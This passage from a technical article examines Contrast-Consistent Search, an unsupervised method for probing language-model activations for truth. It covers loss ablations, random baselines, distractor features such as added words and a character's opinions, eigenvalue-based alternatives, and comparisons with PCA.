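To give N pairs chosen scores, the probe must satisfy 2N conditions, one for each text. It has one adjustable weight for each number in the activation. If there are at least as many weights as conditions, and no activation is a linear combination of the others, some set of weights will produce any chosen scores. Mean subtraction restricts the choice slightly, because the scores of the "Yes" texts must average zero, as must those of the "No" texts. A probe therefore can't give every "Yes" text a positive score. It can still produce any labelling that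 contains both answers by using scores of different sizes, such as +1 for three questions and −3 for the fourth. Multiplying all the weights by a large enough number then pushes the outputs arbitrarily close to 0 and 1.

For the four questions, mean subtraction and linearity together exclude only two of the 16 labellings, "always Yes" and "always No". A probe would produce these two if it responded only to the answer word, which mean subtraction is meant to prevent. A probe can still produce any of the other 14 if the activations vary independently in six dimensions.

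Real activations are much longer. GPT-J's have 4,096 numbers, enough by this argument to fit any mixed labelling of up to 2,049 pairs, which is well above the 600 training questions in one prompt wording. UnifiedQA's have 1,024 numbers, which gives a limit of 513 pairs, slightly below 600. Burns and colleagues usually trained on about nine wordings at once, or about 5,400 pairs, which exceeds both limits. Linearity therefore excluded many labellings in their main experiments, but it would exclude very few in a small study with a single prompt.

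With enough pairs, a feature other than truth can satisfy the loss only if the model itself encodes that feature along a direction. For example, the animal rule requires the probe to give high scores to "animal, Yes" and "no animal, No", and low scores to the other two combinations. If the model has one direction for "names an animal" and another for "ends in Yes", but none that combines them, the probe can only add the two features. The first two combinations then have the same total score as the other two, so the probe can't score both of the first two high and both of the others low. The rule can work only if the model also encodes the exclusive-or of the two features in a direction of its own.

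Truth also combines two things, the right answer to the question and the answer word in the text. "Is grass green? Yes" is true because the two agree, and so is "Is Paris in Spain? No". A model that evaluates the completed text has to compute this combination, but it has no obvious need to compute the one with animals. This is the best argument for CCS against the theorems, but it depends on how models organise their activations, which the loss does not affect.

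### Training with one term at a time

If the probe found truth because of the consistency law, removing the consistency term should greatly reduce its accuracy. Schouten and Bloem removed each term of the loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well, using the answer-word activations of Llama-2-7b and the symmetrised confidence term. The table gives mean accuracies over random starting points.

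| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and their countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency term lowers accuracy by six points on one of the five datasets and hardly at all on the other four, while removing the confidence term lowers it by 26 to 35 points on each.

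The confidence term is usually said to prevent the trivial solution in which every output is one half. A linear probe can reach that solution if its weights shrink to zero or if it finds a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Such a direction always exists when there are fewer training texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem blocked both routes by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing the directions without variation from the data. Training with the consistency term alone still reached only 58% to 74% accuracy.

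A probe can satisfy the consistency law without measuring anything, even if its direction is not completely empty. If the activations vary very little along the direction, all scores are close to zero, all outputs are close to one half, and every pair adds up to nearly one. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the sum of the two scores should be small relative to the scores themselves, a requirement they call relative contrast consistency. The confidence term makes up for this weakness in the consistency loss by steering training towards directions with larger variation, which also affects what the probe finds.

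The confidence term alone also has a trivial solution, a probe that outputs zero for every input. Schouten and Bloem's probes can't reach it, because they have no constant term and the centred scores average zero. Mean subtraction therefore helps exclude a solution that the loss is supposed to exclude.

### Twenty directions and a random one

The theorems allow an enormous number of low-loss probes but give no example from a real model. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, looked for some in UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reaches at least 90% accuracy. Following an idea from the researcher Nora Belrose, Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. When the probes were trained on all datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over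 the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% to 91% after the first direction was removed.

Burns hoped that truth would be one of only a few candidates, so that a little extra information would identify it. Choosing one of 20 directions would take four or five yes-or-no decisions. But Roger found that combinations of good directions are often good too. If each of the 20 can be in or out of a combination, there are about a million combinations, and choosing one takes 20 decisions.

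These probes differ from the arbitrary labellings of Theorem 1, though, because two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of the same questions must agree on at least 83% of them. A member of the CCS team replied that the paper never claimed to have found a unique direction, and that 20 directions that sort texts into roughly the same two groups would be equivalent for its purposes.

The 20 directions may even all carry the same feature. Roger argued against this because removing the single direction from the average false text to the average true text reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance. But a commenter on Roger's post suspected that this result followed from linear algebra, and a simple case supports this suspicion. Suppose a model stores the same truth value in 20 coordinates, each with a little noise. Each coordinate makes a good probe, and all are at right angles to one another.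 The difference between the averages points along all 20 at once, so removing it erases the truth value from every coordinate and leaves only noise. One feature with 20 copies would therefore produce both the 20 working directions and the drop to chance.

Roger also measured how accurate a probe is before any training. Random directions averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Only a small part of that comes from taking whichever reading scores better, since coin-flip answers to 400 test questions would average about 52% when scored this way. The rest must come from the activations, which evidently separate right from wrong answers along a great many directions. The CCS team member took this as a sign that truth is prominent in the model, and noted that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors by a factor of five.

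Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) also tested random directions in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, averaging the results over five datasets. For UnifiedQA, they report separate results for the encoder, which reads the input, and the decoder, which produces the output.

| Activations | Random | CCS | PCA on pair differences | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 64% | 69% | 74% | 88% |
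| UnifiedQA, decoder | 63% | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| DeBERTa | 73% | 77% | 86% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo | 56% | 55% | 57% | 76% |
| **Average** | **64%** | **71%** | **73%** | **87%** |

On average, CCS is seven points more accurate than a random direction and 21 points more accurate than the usual benchmark of 50%. On GPT-Neo, it does no better than a random direction. The 21-point figure overstates what minimising the loss contributes, because much of the accuracy is already there before training.

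Another of Roger's results supports CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes trained on each. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary labelling to carry over from film reviews to stories, so the probe must detect something the datasets share.

### Are the outputs probabilities?

The consistency law concerns probabilities, but Fry and colleagues think the probe's outputs should not be called probabilities, and they recommend abandoning that framing. One reason is that CCS's answer depends only on which of the two texts scores higher. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds one half exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, which happens exactly when the "Yes" text has a higher score than the "No" text. Outputs of (0.52, 0.49), (0.95, 0.05) and (0.99, 0.90) therefore all lead to the same answer, even though the last pair badly violates the consistency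 law.

Such violations do occur. When Roger measured the loss on new questions, it was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. The probes had overfitted their training pairs and often rated both answers to a new question as true, or both as false. Their accuracy stayed high because they usually gave the right answer a higher score than the wrong one. The CCS team confirmed that the histogram of separated outputs in the 2022 paper came from training data. A team member added that this distinction matters less for an unsupervised method, which can always train on the questions it has to answer. That would restore consistency on those questions, but it would be weak evidence of anything, because pairs are easy to fit when activation vectors have many dimensions.

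A probe's outputs can't be relied on as probabilities either, because a probe that looks more confident can be less accurate. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, Fry and colleagues found that the outputs of a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder looked much more confident than those of a probe on its decoder. The encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time and the decoder probe 97.8%.

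Fry and colleagues then built a loss without any probabilities:

L = λ × σₘ² − (1 − λ) × σ_d²

Here σ_d² is the average squared difference between the two scores of a pair, and σₘ² is the average squared sum. Minimising L moves the members of each pair apart while keeping their midpoint near zero, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With one choice of λ, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with 0.78 between separate runs of CCS itself. With another, average accuracy rose to 76%, five percentage points above CCS, though Fry and colleagues used labels to help choose λ. The comparison suggests that CCS roughly searches for a direction that places the members of each pair far apart and evenly around zero. The probability law is one way to express that goal, and other ways work about as well.

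### Questions without a true answer

The confidence term pushes the outputs away from one half on every question, whatever the outputs mean. This is harmless for questions about cats and sums, but some questions have no true or false answer, and a good method should not classify them as either. Canavan and colleagues tested this in 2026 by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They edited the political texts to remove anything objectively right or wrong. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, incorrect ones very low, and the political claims somewhere in between.

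To measure this, they mixed the scores from both sources in equal parts and calculated the share of the total variance that came from within the mathematics scores. The share would be 100% if all political claims had the same score, halfway between those of right and wrong solutions, and 50% if the two sources had identical score distributions. On Llama 3.1 70B, every unsupervised method, and every method trained on easy labelled questions, stayed below 60%. Some of these methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of more than 0.8, yet their scores for political claims were about as confident as their scores for mathematics.

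CCS failed differently, by separating the mathematics from the political claims. Theorem 1 allows this. "Is this a mathematics question?" has a yes-or-no answer for every item, so a probe can follow it with zero loss. An ideal probe would output one half for both texts of a political pair, for a loss of 0.25 per pair. With equal numbers of mathematics and political questions, its average loss would be at least 0.125, so the loss would favour a probe that sorted perfectly by subject, which would have a loss of zero.

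The experiment doesn't isolate the confidence term, however. Methods that only prompt the model lack this term and were overconfident too. Canavan and colleagues also call the mixture unrealistic, and they attribute the sorting by source to the large difference between the two kinds of text. A supervised probe did well after training with a target of one half for the political claims, so the activations contain enough information to treat those claims as neither true nor false, but the probe needed labels marking them that way.

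## Why the search settles on one direction rather than another

Farquhar and colleagues added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both texts in every pair, and some of their CCS probes then sorted the questions by the added word. A reader of the paper objected that this should be impossible. Because both texts in a pair end with the same word, a probe that detected "Banana" would give them equal outputs, which the consistency term penalises. Its loss could never fall below 0.2, while the loss of a probe for truth can get arbitrarily close to zero.

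The objection is correct about a probe that detects the added word. But the probes that sorted by "Banana" and "Shed" must have detected another feature, one that differs between the two texts.

### A word that appears in both texts

Three facts about each text matter here, and each can take the value +1 or −1:

- a is the answer word: +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No".
- s is the right answer to the question: +1 if it is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No".
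- h is the added word: +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed".

The product a·s is +1 when the answer word agrees with the right answer, so it represents whether the text is true. The product a·h is +1 for texts that pair "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed". Both products are exclusive-or features.

Suppose a model has a separate direction for each of these five quantities, and a·h has three times the scale of the others. Suppose also that half of the right answers are "Yes", and that the added words are split evenly and independently of the right answers.

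| Feature | "Yes" text | "No" text | Difference | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word, a | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Right answer, s | s | s | 0 | 0 |
| Added word, h | h | h | 0 | 0 |
| Truth, a·s | s | −s | 2s | 4 |
| Distractor, a·h | 3h | −3h | 6h | 36 |

The answer word makes the same difference in every pair, so subtracting the mean removes it. The right answer and the added word are the same in both halves of a pair, so they cancel when one half is subtracted from the other. That leaves two products: the answer word times the right answer, which represents truth, and the answer word times the added word, which is the distractor. PCA on the pair differences selects the distractor because its variance is nine times as large.

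On a "Banana" question, the "Yes" text then scores 3 and the "No" text −3, so the probe answers "Yes". On a "Shed" question, the scores are reversed, so the probe answers "No". The probe's answers match the added word every time, although it never reads the added word alone. It also satisfies the consistency requirement perfectly. Because the words were chosen at random, it gets half the questions right.

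A distractor that is correlated with truth would be harder to notice. If h were a popular opinion that is right on 80% of the questions, the direction of greatest variance would tilt slightly towards truth but would still follow the opinion on every question. The probe would be 80% accurate, and its scores would not show that it had found the opinion instead of truth.

### Do models have such directions?

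The example assumes that the model has a direction for a·h. When this assumption was challenged, a member of the paper's team said that their plots of the activations did show such directions, although the paper doesn't include those plots. The team member also suggested that these directions could be useful, because if a model has directions for two binary features and for their exclusive-or, a later layer can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum.

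The reader found this hard to believe and tested it on Llama-2-13B, using statements about the locations of cities. Half the statements were negated, and each had "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of it. A linear probe on layer 14 could read the exclusive-or of the speaker's name and the presence of "not" almost perfectly, though a model has no obvious reason to compute it. The probe could still do so after the reader had centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, which made "not" itself unreadable. Other pairs of features gave the same result, including "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

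A little algebra makes this less surprising. The average activation for each combination of a and h can always take the form

f(a, h) = m + a·u + h·v + a·h·w,

where m, u, v and w are vectors. The exclusive-or direction is w, and

w = ¼ × [f(+,+) − f(+,−) − f(−,+) + f(−,−)].

This vector is zero only if changing "No" to "Yes" shifts the activation by exactly the same amount in "Banana" texts as in "Shed" texts. A language model combines its inputs in many nonlinear steps, so an exactly equal shift would be a coincidence. Some exclusive-or direction is therefore almost inevitable, but it matters only if it is large enough to stand out from the noise.

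The size of the exclusive-or between the speaker's name and the word "not" seems to depend on what the model has learned. With the model's weights shuffled, probes could still detect the names and "not", but they did no better on the exclusive-or than the 75% that a probe can reach by combining those two features. In the intact model, "not" appeared in the direction of greatest variance, the speaker's name in the third, and the exclusive-or only from about the sixth onwards, so it was weaker than either of the other two. In pair differences, however, those two features cancel or disappear when the means are subtracted, so even a weak exclusive-or can be the largest feature left.

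Bürger and colleagues also found one product of this kind in several models, a polarity-sensitive direction that is truth multiplied by polarity.

Farquhar and colleagues offer a simpler interpretation of another of their experiments, in which the prompt gives a character's opinion of a film review. If the character thinks the review is "positive" and the text ends with "positive", the two words match. A probe that detected matching words would give the same answers as one that tracked the character's opinion, so the results can't distinguish between them. Both are a·h in the notation above. The matching explanation is plausible because detecting repetition helps a model predict text, but it doesn't apply to "Banana" and "Shed", which match neither answer.

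More centring wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Truth, like the distractors, is a product of the answer word and another feature, so removing every such product would remove truth too. Correcting selectively requires knowing or guessing which texts share a distractor. Cluster normalisation uses groups found in the data as that guess and centres the activations within each group.

### Why the confidence term favours large variance

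PCA on pair differences favours directions with large variance by definition. CCS also favours them, but less explicitly, through its confidence term. Schouten and Bloem's ablations showed that CCS depends far more on this term than on the consistency term. On IMDb, the consistency term mainly made the results more reliable. Without it, the standard deviation across 30 starting points was nine percentage points, compared with less than one for the full loss.

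The reason lies in how the two terms respond to small scores. Write z⁺ and z⁻ for a probe's scores on the two texts, before it converts them to probabilities, and m for the larger of their absolute values. Close to zero, with the symmetrised confidence term,

confidence term ≈ ¼ − m/4

consistency term ≈ (z⁺ + z⁻)²/16.

The confidence term falls in proportion to the size of the scores, while the consistency term grows only with the square of their sum. The table lists the exact values for a few pairs of scores.

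| Scores (z⁺, z⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.002 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| (1, 1) | 0.214 | 0.072 | 0.286 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

At a score magnitude of 0.1, opposite scores and equal scores have almost the same loss, and both are better than zero. Early in training, the loss therefore mostly rewards larger scores, whether opposite or equal. At a magnitude of 1, the consistency term matters enough that equal scores are worse than zero.

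A probe can increase the size of its scores in two ways. It can lengthen its weight vector, which doesn't change its answers, or it can turn towards a direction along which the activations vary more. In the example with "Banana" and "Shed", a weight of 1 along the truth direction gives scores of ±1 and a loss of 0.072, while the same weight along the distractor gives scores of ±3 and a loss of 0.002. The truth probe would need three times the weight to reach the same loss.

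Schouten and Bloem checked this effect by measuring how much of a trained probe's direction lies within the first few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. On IMDb, this share was almost zero for probes trained with the consistency term alone. Adding the confidence term increased it, and probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a similarity close to zero.

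A preference for large variance helps when truth varies a lot, which it often does because of how the pairs are constructed, especially at the answer word. But Schouten and Bloem point out that the same preference steers the probe away from the feature of interest when that feature is less prominent.

### Why the starting point matters

PCA always gives the same direction for the same data, but CCS can settle on either product in the example. Suppose that a probe already follows truth, with scores of ±1, and that training adds a little of the distractor, worth ±0.3. The scores grow to ±1.3 where the two features agree and shrink to ±0.7 where they disagree. The smaller scores raise the loss more than the larger scores lower it, so the average loss rises from 0.072 to 0.078. Training will therefore remove the distractor. By the same reasoning, a probe that mainly follows the distractor will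 lose its truth component.

The search should therefore settle on whichever feature contributes more to the scores at the start. If the initial weights are random and the distractor has three times the scale, truth contributes more in only about one start in five. That would produce a mixture of outcomes like the one Farquhar and colleagues found across their starting points, though real activations contain far more than two features.

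Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. In the example, this rule would make the outcome worse, because at least one of the ten runs would almost certainly find the distractor, and after the same amount of training that run would usually have the lowest loss. Choosing by loss makes CCS more stable, but it also strengthens the bias toward the larger feature.

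### The search as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem replaced the training with a calculation that has no random starting point. They wanted a direction along which the difference between the two scores of a pair is large compared with the scores themselves. One way to measure this is to subtract the squared scores from the squared difference:

(z⁺ − z⁻)² − [(z⁺)² + (z⁻)²] = −2·z⁺·z⁻

The result is positive when the scores have opposite signs and negative when they have the same sign, and it grows with their size. Schouten and Bloem call the method Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC). Put the centred "Yes" activations in the rows of a matrix X₊ and their "No" partners in the same rows of X₋. The directions are then the solutions of

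−(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊)·v = ν·v.

A vector v that solves such an equation is an eigenvector of the matrix, meaning the matrix stretches it without turning it. Its eigenvalue ν here equals the sum of −2·z⁺·z⁻ over all pairs, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the best single direction. The eigenvector with the next-largest eigenvalue is the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Starting from the sums of the paired activations instead of their differences gives the same directions in the opposite order.

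They also tried replacing the subtraction with a ratio, dividing the variance of the differences by the variance of the scores, which they call Ratio-Relative Contrast (RRC). The next table shows all three measures for the earlier example and for a direction of pure noise, along which the two texts in a pair vary independently, each with a variance of 4.

| Direction | PCA on pair differences | DRC | RRC |
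|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, a·s | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Distractor, a·h | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| Added word, h | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Independent noise | 8 | 0 | 1 |

PCA ranks the noise above truth because noise also makes the two texts differ. DRC gives the noise a value of zero because the two texts' noise scores are opposite no more often than they are alike. This could explain the results at the full stop, where PCA fell almost to chance on three datasets, while DRC reached 93% on the comparisons, 99% on the city statements and 93% on the Amazon reviews.

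DRC still scores the distractor above truth because it continues to reward scale (large variance). RRC removes that reward, so truth, the distractor and any mixture of the two tie with a ratio of exactly 2, the highest possible value.

Independent noise in the scores breaks the tie, again in favour of the larger feature. With a noise variance of 1, the ratio is 1.5 for truth and 1.9 for the distractor. This may be why the two versions performed so similarly in the experiments. Both almost matched CCS where it gave the same accuracy from every starting point. In the other cases, their accuracy mostly fell between that of its best and worst runs.

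The reformulation left one problem unsolved. When truth is correlated with another feature, the direction that best separates true texts from false ones can differ from the direction in which one must move an activation to make the model treat a false text as true. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find the two directions separately, but both versions of the method force them to be the same.

Even so, researchers can use the eigenvalues, which don't require labels, as a warning that CCS may be unreliable. If the pairs differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others, as it is for the Amazon reviews. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the values are spread over many directions. Schouten and Bloem found this spread in exactly the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

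### Sentiment in a dataset about causes

COPA, the dataset of causes and effects, has two eigenvalues that stand out. Each prompt describes an event, lists two possible causes or effects, asks which is more likely, and ends with "choice 1" or "choice 2". The first DRC direction is right 53% of the time. CCS does little better, with a median accuracy of 55% over 30 starting points and a best run of 68%.

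Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores to find out what the first direction represents. Three of these examples appear below.

| Event | Option with the higher score | Option with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner. (3.06) | I lit a candle. (−2.18) |
| The shirt shrunk. | I poured bleach on it. (1.69) | I put it in the dryer. (−2.16) |
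| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. (3.23) | His guests were gracious. (−2.25) |

The more unpleasant option always gets the higher score. That option is the sensible answer for the smoke alarm but not for the shirt or the dinner. When neither option is unpleasant, the direction responds weakly even if the right answer is obvious. For "I pushed the gas pedal", the option that the car accelerated scores 0.04, and the option that its door opened scores 0.33.

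The second direction gives the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more than the best CCS run, and Schouten and Bloem conclude that it "likely" represents truth. Their interpretation of the first direction is also tentative, since it comes from reading examples and not from a test against sentiment labels. But both interpretations fit the first direction's poor accuracy. PCA on pair differences shows the same pattern, with 54% accuracy for its first component and 71% for its second.

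COPA also contains a natural version of the "Banana" example. Both texts in a pair contain both options and differ only in the final "1" or "2". Let h be +1 if choice 1 is the more unpleasant option and −1 if choice 2 is. The unpleasantness of the option the text names is then a·h. Nobody added this feature to confuse the method, and it is useful to a model for predicting the next text, because the tone of the chosen option affects what follows. This makes it better evidence than an artificial pair of words that such distractors occur in ordinary data.

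Without labels, a researcher could tell from the eigenvalues that COPA's pairs probably differ in two ways, but not which direction is truth. RTE shows a similar pattern, with the first component of the pair differences right 49% of the time at the answer word and the second 68%. In both datasets, the model appears to encode something about the right answer, but the pairs differ more in something else.

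### How much of the work do the pairs do?

All of these methods start from the same contrast pairs, and the pairs may matter more than the choice of loss. Farquhar and colleagues credit this point to Scott Emmons, who argued in 2023 that most of CCS's success comes from its contrast pairs. His evidence came from the original CCS paper, in which Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two methods that have no consistency loss. One was PCA on the pair differences. The other, bimodal search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate groups.

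| Model | CCS | PCA on pair differences | Bimodal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| T5 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| **Mean of these five** | **71.2%** | **70.1%** | **70.2%** |
| T0, left out of the mean | 77.6% | 65.3% | 79.0% |

On average, PCA's accuracy is within about one percentage point of CCS's, and its improvement over the 50% expected from guessing is 95% as large. Emmons suspected that even the remaining gap might have nothing to do with consistency. CCS can adjust a constant that shifts the boundary between "Yes" and "No", while the other methods always put it at zero. Emmons proposed testing this with AUROC, which doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

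Emmons compared PCA on differences with earlier work from 2016, in which researchers took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation. That direction represented gender because the researchers had chosen pairs that differ in gender. By the same logic, PCA finds truth in a language model's activations to the extent that someone has written pairs that differ mainly in truth.

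This doesn't mean that consistency is irrelevant, because PCA on pair differences also contains a version of it. Emmons showed this with a calculation that he credits to Nora Belrose. After centring, the variance of the differences along a direction is

average of (z⁺ − z⁻)² = average of (z⁺)² + average of (z⁻)² − 2 × average of z⁺·z⁻.

The two squared terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the total when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. For scores of 1 and −1 the total is 4, and for scores of 1 and 1 it is 0. PCA therefore rewards roughly the same properties as CCS without using probabilities. Anthropic described the CCS loss in similar geometric terms in 2026, with a consistency term that is lowest when the two activations are equal and opposite along the probe's direction.

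The calculation affects how to read a comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, who counted how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, independent methods that were right 80% and 75% of the time would agree on 65% of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely and take the agreement as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect.

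The comparison supports only the narrower claim that CCS and PCA usually find similar things. The probability law in the CCS loss seems to add little, but PCA doesn't ignore consistency, since subtracting one text from the other already rewards opposite scores. Two methods can also easily agree more than independence would predict, because some questions are easier than others and any two reasonable methods will tend to be right on the same easy ones. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues also found that PCA was generally at least as accurate as CCS on unmodified prompts, and its results varied less between runs.

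Burns and colleagues had interpreted the success of PCA more favourably, as evidence that truth is a salient feature in language models. They supported this by showing that CCS often did well when trained on only a few pairs, and sometimes on just one, although the results varied widely between datasets. A single pair can't show which features are consistent across questions, so the accuracy in the one-pair cases must come from how prominent truth already is in the activations.

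On this view, unsupervised methods work because truth is usually the largest remaining difference between the two texts in a pair. This is an empirical claim about particular models and datasets, and it can be false for a model whose activations encode the answers. For example, T0 had the highest supervised ceiling of the six models, but PCA was less accurate on its activations than on those of any other model except GPT-J.

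## Experiments in which the methods find something other than truth

If unsupervised methods find the largest remaining difference between the two texts in a pair, adding a larger difference should change what they find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding meaningless words, a character's opinion of a film review, and a character who always gives wrong answers about companies.

Each experiment compared an ordinary prompt with an altered one. The models were Chinchilla, T5 (the 11-billion-parameter version) and T5-FLAN-XXL (the same T5 model further trained to follow instructions). The questions came from IMDb film reviews, BoolQ, and DBpedia, a collection of short texts in 14 categories such as "company", "animal" and "film". The methods tested were CCS, PCA on pair differences, and k-means, which divides the pair differences into two groups, each clustered around its own centre.

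They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all 50 results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss. For CCS, the seed determines only the probe's starting weights. In two of the three experiments on Chinchilla, changing those weights was enough to change what the probe found.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

The ordinary prompt is a film review followed by "the sentiment of this example is" and then "positive" or "negative". The altered version adds a full stop and another word after the answer. That word is "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

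On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompt. With the altered prompt, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word, "Banana" or "Shed", with high accuracy. Many CCS runs did this with 100% accuracy, but others didn't. Few of those others can have found the sentiment, or the accuracy on sentiment would have been above chance.

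The added word also changes the token at which the activations are read. The last token belongs to the answer in the ordinary prompt and to "Banana" or "Shed" in the altered one. This could cause part of the drop in accuracy, since Schouten and Bloem found that a similar move, from the answer word to the full stop, could ruin PCA on some datasets. But the move made no difference to PCA on film reviews in their Llama-2 experiments, and it wouldn't explain why a probe sorts by the added word without a single mistake. Adding "Banana" to every review would separate the effect of the move from the effect of using two different words.

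The added words had less effect on DBpedia, where the right answer remained the most prominent difference in Chinchilla's activations and the added word came second. PCA and k-means therefore still did well, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the word. On BoolQ, the results resembled those for film reviews, although accuracy was already low with the ordinary prompt.

T5 showed a similar pattern on film reviews and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, its unsupervised probes were near chance even without the added words, although a supervised probe could solve the task. Farquhar and colleagues infer that T5 encodes the answer, but not prominently enough for the unsupervised methods to find it. The supervised result supports this inference less than it appears to, because they measured the probe's accuracy on its own training data, and a probe with enough weights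 can fit almost any labels.

### A character with an opinion

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody expects a real dataset to have "Banana" after half its reviews. Their next distractor is the opinion of a character named Alice. In the prompt, Alice is an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, and everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. A sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" follows the review, with her opinion chosen at random. The text then ends with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

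On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups. In the PCA plots, the activations separated first by Alice's opinion and then, within each opinion group, by the review's sentiment, so the model still encoded the sentiment. The probes tracked Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment at every layer the researchers tried.

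It is less clear what the probes had found. A probe might simply match the last word to Alice's, or it might respond to how likely the text is. In the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so "I think it is positive" is a likely ending whenever she thinks so. That ending is arguably even true, since it describes the speaker's opinion and the speaker is presumably one of the people who copy her. The probe is still a poor judge of film reviews under any of these readings, but they weaken the conclusion that it had found a representation of somebody else's beliefs.

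### A character who won't say "company"

Each prompt in the third experiment shows three worked examples in which Alice chooses between two possible topics for a short text, followed by a new text with two more choices. The prompt doesn't state her opinion on the new text. In the ordinary version, she answers all three examples correctly. In the altered version, she gives the wrong answer whenever the text is about a company, because she is an anti-capitalist and wants to avoid the word "company". The prompt explains this at some length and adds that she will do it again in the next example.

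Half of the test questions concerned companies and the other half came from the remaining 13 categories. A probe that follows Alice perfectly would get all the company questions wrong and all the rest right, so its overall accuracy would be 50%, and reversing its answers wouldn't change that. Overall accuracy therefore can't be used to determine which end of the direction means "true". Farquhar and colleagues determined this using only the non-company questions, then looked at the company questions separately.

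On those company questions, the CCS runs split again, and almost half of the probes trained on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, although CCS did relatively well on the other topics. PCA and k-means usually gave the right topic for companies too. With "Banana" and "Shed" the pattern was the reverse, and PCA and k-means picked up the distractor more consistently than CCS did. The reversal fits the explanation that PCA always takes the largest difference, while the result of CCS also depends on where the search starts. In the PCA plots, the activations formed four clusters, divided by the right answer and by Alice's answer, so both features were present even when PCA found the right one.

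The exact wording of the prompt complicates this result. The two texts in a pair end with *Alice says "Choice 1"* and *Alice says "Choice 2"*. If Alice always avoids the word "company", the true sentence about a company text is the one in which she gives the wrong topic. A CCS probe that follows her could be tracking whether the completed sentence is literally true, while a probe that gives the right topic is tracking what the text is about. A defender of CCS could fairly say that the runs that followed Alice did find truth. Even so, about half the runs followed Alice and half tracked the topic, and neither the training data nor the loss specified which one the researcher wanted.

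On T5, CCS failed in another way, with both the ordinary and the altered prompt. It did much better on companies than on other topics, where it was right only about 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that it had mostly learned to tell whether a topic was "company". A probe that always chooses the option "company" gets every company question right but has little information for answering the rest. No character in the ordinary prompt disliked companies, so the distractor came from the dataset, in which half of all texts belonged to one category.

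### The model trained to follow instructions

The methods were harder to divert from truth on T5-FLAN-XXL, as the table shows. For the two experiments with several datasets, the Chinchilla columns give the results for film reviews.

| Distractor | CCS on Chinchilla | PCA and k-means on Chinchilla | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Runs split, many following the word | Follow the word | More resistant, but CCS runs split |
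| Alice's stated opinion | Follows Alice | Follow Alice | Methods mostly follow Alice after five statements of her opinion, but CCS runs split |
| Alice's wrong answers about companies | Runs split, almost half following Alice | Mostly give the right topic | Methods give the right topic |

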